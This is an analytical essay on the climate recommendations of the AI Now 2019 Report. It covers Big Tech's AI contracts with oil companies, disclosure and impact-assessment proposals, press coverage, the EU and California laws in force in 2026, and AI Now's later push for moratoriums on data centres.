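Chidambaram doubted that AI was doing much for oil companies. "The sundae they're selling is the cloud," he said, and analytics were the cherries on top, because oil companies disliked letting outsiders analyse what they knew about their reserves. A few months later, Axios' *Climate activists target Big Tech over fossil fuel work* (2020) said instead that oil companies could not use their data efficiently without AI. If Chidambaram was right, the cloud companies had oversold their product and AI Now had taken the advertising too literally.

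The best-supported argument is that one firm's extra output displaces another's. Greenpeace already accounts for this in its figure by halving the emissions from the liquids. For displacement to cancel all of those emissions, OPEC countries or other large producers would have to cut output by as much as the Permian gained, and Greenpeace assumes that they do not coordinate in this way.

Neither side gave methane enough attention. Chidambaram suggested that AI could in time help find leaks from wells and pipelines. Over twenty years, a tonne of methane warms the planet about 86 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so preventing 40,000 tonnes of leaks a year would offset the 3.4 million tonnes. A reduction of that size is plausible, because 40,000 tonnes is only about 0.7 percent of the gas ExxonMobil expected to produce in the Permian, but Chidambaram gave no measurements. A cloud company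 could also sell leak detection and refuse to help with drilling.

Aseem Prakash, a political scientist at the University of Washington, said that a cloud provider runs servers more efficiently than an oil company does. This is probably true, but the emissions avoided by using less electricity for computing are small compared with those from the oil. He also thought that lower costs could free money for cleaner energy, but they could equally make more wells profitable to drill.

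The suppliers' claim that they are helping their customers change has the least support. Amazon's stated policy was to provide cloud services to energy companies to speed up their renewable business, and Greenpeace found one example of this. Amazon's deal with BP is slightly better evidence. BP closed two European data centres, moved 900 applications to Amazon's cloud and agreed to supply Amazon with renewable power, according to Vice's *Amazon's New Rationale for Working With Big Oil*. But the power was for Amazon's data centres, and the deal did not commit BP to producing less oil.

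### From 2020 to 2026

Google changed its policy first. In May 2020 it confirmed that it would no longer build custom AI tools to speed up oil and gas extraction (O'Brien 2020, *Google says it won't build AI tools for oil and gas drillers*, Associated Press). This commitment met most of what Amazon's employees had asked of their own company. It did not end existing contracts, and Google could still rent general computing to drillers or to firms such as Schlumberger that write software for them. It is unclear from public evidence whether Google has kept the commitment, which also covers less than it did in 2020 because customers can now adapt a general-purpose model themselves.

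Microsoft made no such promise, and its January 2020 plan to become "carbon negative" by 2030 left its oil contracts in place. Lucas Joppa, then its chief environmental officer, defended a gradual approach: "Any clear-eyed person recognizes that this happens over time," he told Clancy (2020) in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the climate cloud*. As of 2026, Microsoft still advertises AI to the oil and gas industry under the heading "Accelerate the energy transition".

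Microsoft employees kept pressuring the company over its oil industry ties, with little success. It announced dozens of new deals with the industry over seven years, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft Employees Pressured the Company Over Its Oil Industry Ties*, a summary of a 2024 report by the magazine Grist. One account manager resigned after nearly ten years, citing a colleague's 2023 post that Azure was "unlocking previously inaccessible reserves". In The Nation's podcast episode *The Dirty Alliance Between Tech and the Oil Industry* (2025), JS Tan described seeing Microsoft's tools help Chevron extract more. By the summer of 2022, Amazon was helping drillers run simulations to get as much oil as possible from existing wells, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Big Tech Helps Big Oil Pump More, Belying Climate Pledges*. These accounts are better evidence than conference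 titles that the tools are used for extraction, but they don't include the number of barrels.

By 2026 oil companies were also selling to the AI industry. Chevron signed a twenty-year agreement to power a Microsoft data centre in West Texas, according to a headline cdrnsf shared on a technology forum (*Chevron signs 20-year power agreement with Microsoft for West Texas data center*). A Chevron executive called such projects "a platform for growth" in Fortune's *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (2026). One forum commenter said they are attractive because Permian oil wells also produce gas, the pipelines are full, and drillers have at times had to pay to get rid of the gas. A data centre that burns the gas could therefore make it easier to pump more oil. Microsoft would have to count the emissions from the electricity in its footprint, but not those from the oil.

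## The climate recommendations and the report's reception

Crawford and colleagues made two climate recommendations in the AI Now 2019 Report. In recommendation 5, they asked governments to make AI companies publish their climate impact. In recommendation 10, they asked anyone assessing an AI system's social effects to consider climate, health and displacement too. Neither recommendation would have stopped an oil contract. Press coverage of the report was mostly about emotion recognition. European and Californian laws now require some of the disclosure sought in recommendation 5, though there is no record of anyone crediting AI Now with those laws. By 2026, AI Now wanted to halt new data centres as well as measure their impact.

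### Recommendation 5: disclosure

Recommendation 5 has four parts. The main one is that governments should require large AI providers to disclose the climate impact of AI development to the public, as they already do with carmakers and airlines. In 2019 outsiders had only the information that companies volunteered. Greenpeace had asked them for basic facts, such as the size of their data centres and the share of renewable power. It called Amazon's cloud business "almost completely non-transparent", as Dobbe and Whittaker noted. The recommendation does not define a large provider. Because it refers to AI development, it is also unclear whether companies would have to count the everyday use of finished models, which accounts for most of the computing.

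Developers and researchers would also get notices showing the climate impact of their work. Suppose a researcher rents eight chips, each drawing 300 watts, for a week. With the overhead and the average American emission rate that Strubell and colleagues used, the job takes about 640 kWh and emits about 276 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If she saw that figure beforehand, she could move the job to a region with cleaner power or run fewer trials. Businesses need the same information. Amazon had close to half of the cloud market, and Dobbe and Whittaker pointed out that its customers could not work out their footprints without its data. Google began giving cloud customers estimates of their emissions in 2021 and Amazon did so in 2022, but both acted voluntarily.

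The third part keeps climate reporting separate from carbon offsets, which are reductions that a company pays for elsewhere and subtracts from its own total. Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes one year and buys offsets for 20,000, then emits 150,000 tonnes the next year and buys offsets for 90,000. Its net figure falls by a quarter, from 80,000 tonnes to 60,000, while its actual emissions rise by half. Offsets can also be worthless if they pay for reductions that would have happened anyway, such as sparing a forest that nobody planned to cut down. If half of each year's offsets were worthless, the correct net figure would have risen from 90,000 tonnes to 105,000. A reader can't detect either problem from the reported net figure alone.

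Crawford and colleagues added this rule, since the October post does not mention offsets. They extended it to other ways of reducing a reported footprint. For instance, Google's figure of 4.3 tonnes for training GShard already deducts clean power the company bought, so Google would also have to give the figure before the deduction.

Finally, governments should use the data when they make AI policy. A health ministry planning to put AI into every hospital would have to consider the emissions along with the price. Dobbe and Whittaker had cited a British review of policy in thirteen areas outside energy. The reviewers found only one document on industry, business and innovation with a dedicated analysis of how such policies affect the energy system.

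### Recommendation 10: impact assessments

An Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a structured review of how an automated system is likely to affect people, done before or during its use. AI Now had published a design for public agencies to use in 2018. These assessments usually cover bias, discrimination and due process. Recommendation 10 adds climate, health and "geographical displacement" in only a couple of sentences.

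In the recommendation, "displacement" could mean evictions and gentrification around technology companies. Erin McElroy, one of the sixteen authors, led a project that mapped these. It could also mean people being driven from their homes by extreme weather, which Dobbe and Whittaker had written about. An assessor would need to know which meaning to look for.

This short recommendation could cover more than the longer one. A company could fully comply with recommendation 5 and still leave out the oil that its software helps a customer pump, because that oil isn't part of the company's own footprint. An honest climate assessment of the software would have to include that oil, but no law required Microsoft or ExxonMobil to make one.

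### What was left of the October proposals

Dobbe and Whittaker had made seven proposals. Only two of them clearly survive in the recommendations:

| October proposal | In the recommendations of December |
|---|---|
| 1. Mandate transparency | Yes, in recommendation 5 |
| 2. Account for the whole supply chain, including mining and waste | No |
| 3. Don't settle for efficiency | No, though the rule on offsets also favours absolute totals |
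| 4. Analyse the climate effects of policies outside energy | Yes, in recommendations 5 and 10 |
| 5. Join technology regulation to green new deal policy | Only as far as governments use the data |
| 6. Curb the use of AI for fossil fuel extraction | No |
| 7. Stop the use of AI against climate refugees | Not by name, though other recommendations restrict surveillance |

The most important loss is the sixth recommendation, to regulate the use of AI for fossil fuel extraction. Dobbe and Whittaker had called such regulation "necessary". They relied on a 2015 study by McGlade and Ekins, who found that a third of the world's oil reserves, half of its gas and over 80 percent of its coal must stay unused until 2050 to keep warming to 2°C. Crawford and colleagues kept the evidence about oil contracts in the climate section but asked no government to act on it. They have not explained why. Such a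 rule would be hard to write, because a program that maps rock layers can help both to find oil and to choose a site for geothermal power.

Recommendation 7 comes closest to addressing the oil contracts. It would give technology workers the right to know what they are building and to contest harmful uses. This would leave employees to challenge the contracts, as workers at Amazon and Microsoft had already done.

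### The press and the critics

At AI Now's symposium on 2 October 2019, Crawford and Whittaker discussed five themes of the year, with climate last, according to AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019). Their talk included the figure of 125 flights two weeks before the October post did. It also gave the emissions as 600,000 pounds, as the report does, whereas the post uses kilograms. The climate section may therefore draw on the talk as well as the post.

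Of nine articles about the report, seven led with emotion recognition, software said to detect feelings from a face or voice. On the day of publication, the BBC ran the headline *Emotion-detecting tech should be restricted by law*. Sophos News' *Emotion-detection in AI should be regulated, AI Now says* (2019) followed four days later, and Curry (2019), in *AI Now*, wrote that the institute wanted "emotional AI" regulated. Verdict and Futurism reported the same position, and Futurism referred readers to an MIT Technology Review story about banning the technology. Boing Boing's *AI Now's annual report* (2019) listed emotion detection, facial recognition and diversity in its headline, followed by "and more".

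The other two mentioned climate only as an item in a list. The Next Web led with facial recognition and bias but printed the recommendations, listing climate disclosure fifth. Digital Watch's *AI Now Institute publishes 2019 report* included recommendation 10 in its summary. AI Now lists the BBC story under biometrics on its press list, and its list of climate coverage has nothing earlier than July 2023.

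The press's focus on emotion recognition is easy to understand. The report's first recommendation was to ban the technology, which companies were already selling to vet job applicants. The BBC also found the founder of a company developing similar technology who agreed with AI Now. There was no such conflict to report over climate disclosure, and journalists had covered Strubell and colleagues' figure six months earlier.

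A blogger who reviewed the report eight days after it came out thought it was a stretch to single out computing as especially bad for the environment, and the comparison to 125 flights did not convince him. He was right to doubt that figure, which Google's correction later reduced to fewer than two flights. His objection is weaker against the recommendation for disclosure, because disclosure would have shown whether he was right.

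It is also fair to call the report political and one-sided. Crawford and colleagues wrote in support of the people resisting AI, and Dobbe and Whittaker gave AI's possible climate benefits one sentence, which described them as a theme of industry marketing. *The AI Gambit*, a later paper on the same subject, starts with the benefits, including better understanding of climate change, and then turns to the emissions from AI research. But the case for disclosure does not depend on sharing AI Now's politics, because anyone who expects AI to cut emissions also needs to know its footprint to calculate the net savings.

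A reader commenting on Boing Boing's post made the opposite complaint, that recommendations achieve nothing unless politicians impose real penalties. The criticism fits recommendation 5, which specifies no penalty.

### Thin traces in scholarship

The climate section drew little direct response. Researchers who debated its numbers responded to the papers that had produced them. Patterson and colleagues corrected Strubell's estimate, and Freitag and colleagues reviewed Belkhir and Elmeligi's. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a widely read criticism of large language models, took the 284-tonne figure from Strubell and colleagues. Even a later AI Now page on climate cites Strubell and colleagues directly.

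None of this is evidence that anyone was responding to the report. Citations of Strubell's paper show interest in the footprint of AI, and those of the October post show interest in Dobbe and Whittaker's argument. No scholarly or official paper is known to examine the two recommendations in detail. The closest policy discussion is Dryer's appearance before the Greens in 2021, which concerned AI and the environment generally. For more on disclosure, Climate XChange, a group that tracks American state climate policy, refers readers to AI Now's 2026 work on data centres.

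### The recommendations against the law in 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure about AI itself. Companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document each model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the computing used if they don't know it. This duty began in August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. But companies give the document to regulators on request, not to the public, and the information they owe to developers who build on the model does not include energy. Providers of most open models are exempt. To work out a model's carbon emissions, an official would also need to know where it was trained. The Act requires the Commission to consider by 2028 whether binding energy measures are needed, which is a small step towards using the data in policy.

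Another European law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable power every year. They must also publish figures, except for trade secrets. The EU's database gives the public only totals and keeps the numbers for each site confidential. The reports don't distinguish data centres that train AI models from those that store bank records.

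California goes further on public disclosure. Its 2023 Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act requires American companies that do business in the state and have revenue above a billion dollars to publish their emissions. The state set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline, for emissions from the fuel companies burn and the energy they buy. Emissions from supply chains and the use of products are due in 2027. Business groups have challenged the law in court. Companies have to follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual accounting standard, which keeps offsets out of the main totals. But Amazon can combine emissions from AI with those from its warehouses and delivery vans in a single total. If an AI company rents its computing, emissions from training count as part of its supply chain, so they aren't due until 2027.

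| Part of recommendation 5 | EU AI Act | EU data-centre rules | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures open to the public | No | Partly | Yes |
| AI counted by itself | Yes | No | No |
| Notices to developers | No | No | No |
| Separate from offsets | Yes, because it asks for energy | Yes, because they ask for energy | Yes |

None of these laws alone gives the public a carbon figure for a particular AI model or a company's AI business, as AI Now wanted in 2019. US federal law offers even less. Public Citizen, a consumer group, finds "virtually no federal laws" on the expansion of data centres, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that researchers still don't agree on how to measure AI's environmental impact. State bills are narrower. Climate XChange lists an Illinois proposal on water use and a Michigan proposal to stop officials from signing secrecy agreements with data-centre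 companies.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making partly matches Recommendation 10. It took effect in April 2019, eight months before the report, and gave federal departments until April 2020 to comply. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using any automated decision system developed or bought since then. The assessment places a system at one of four levels according to the likely effects of its decisions, including effects on health and on "the ongoing sustainability of an ecosystem". An assessment of a system for granting fishing licences, for example, would have to consider the effects on fish. However, because the assessment covers the effects of decisions, it leaves out the electricity the computers use, and it does not list displacement among those effects.

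The European Parliament voted in 2023 to include environmental harm in the AI Act's assessment of high-risk systems. Negotiators left it out of the final law, which limits the assessment to fundamental rights. In 2021, 193 countries adopted UNESCO's non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI, under which governments and businesses should assess AI's carbon footprint, energy use and raw materials. That is the nearest match to the AI Now report's recommendation 10 on climate.

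### From disclosure to a moratorium

AI Now has since lost confidence in reviewing one system at a time. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) criticise a "misplaced focus" on whether particular AI systems are good or bad, and want people to judge the industry as a whole. Kak and Myers West had both signed the 2019 report, which called for better assessments of single systems. Dobbe and Whittaker had called the idea that "bigger is better" inherently flawed. Brennan and colleagues still object to the idea, but because the largest companies control the data and computing it depends on. They accept that more of both brought "substantial gains" in performance. They argue for rejecting the industry's present course on large-scale AI, partly because it redirects the energy system away from people's basic needs.

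AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) turns this into a list of demands, with the declared aim of "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data centres in the United States. Disclosure is still one of the demands, in far more detail than in 2019. *Transparency*, a part of the toolkit, calls for monthly figures on energy and water use from every site, public databases run by the states and the federal government, and a rule that operators who do not comply lose their permits. It would also bar companies from claiming that resource use is a trade secret. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed secrecy agreements.

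One of AI Now's examples comes from Oregon, where the city of The Dalles sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use secret and Google paid the city's legal costs. AI Now mistakenly says that Google sued. The city released the figures in 2022, so the case still supports the demand.

AI Now has also returned to the issue of displacement, and wants developers to show, before they get a permit, that a data centre will not push out residents and local businesses. It also wants a federal environmental impact statement for every data centre. Dryer has objected to such statements because developers often supply the analysis. AI Now partly meets this objection by asking for independent assessments to inform residents before public hearings, but it does not explain who would write the impact statements.

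AI Now has become much stricter about the use of fossil fuels to power AI. Its *Prohibit Expansion of the Fossil Fuel Industry for AI Data Centers* cites a forecast that emissions from American data centres will triple by 2035, to 10 percent of the economy's total. The forecast comes from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that also endorsed the toolkit's state and local proposals. In the toolkit, AI Now asks for an end to new fossil fuel permits for data centres and a ban on keeping coal plants open to supply them. It rejects carbon capture outright, whereas in 2019 it only wanted mitigation to be reported separately. It also wants the effects of mining to be considered, as the October post partly proposed in its section on supply chains.

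It still does not recommend limits on AI that helps companies find and pump oil. The toolkit's proposed ban on extraction from federal land would stop some drilling regardless of the software used, but it would not apply to private land, where most of the Permian's wells are.

AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* makes the largest demand, a national, time-limited halt while governments write rules. Local bans can just move a project. After opposition in Memphis, a developer went across the state line into Mississippi, where the project affects the air the same people breathe. Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a moratorium, by executive order. At an event AI Now co-hosted on 19 October 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would press her to sign a broader bill, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major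 Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium*.

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West argue for holding companies accountable instead of imposing a moratorium, which is closer to AI Now's position in 2019. AI Now responds that governments need the pause to set up the oversight. A national pause would prevent another move like the one from Memphis to Mississippi, but companies could still build abroad, in some cases on grids that burn more coal.
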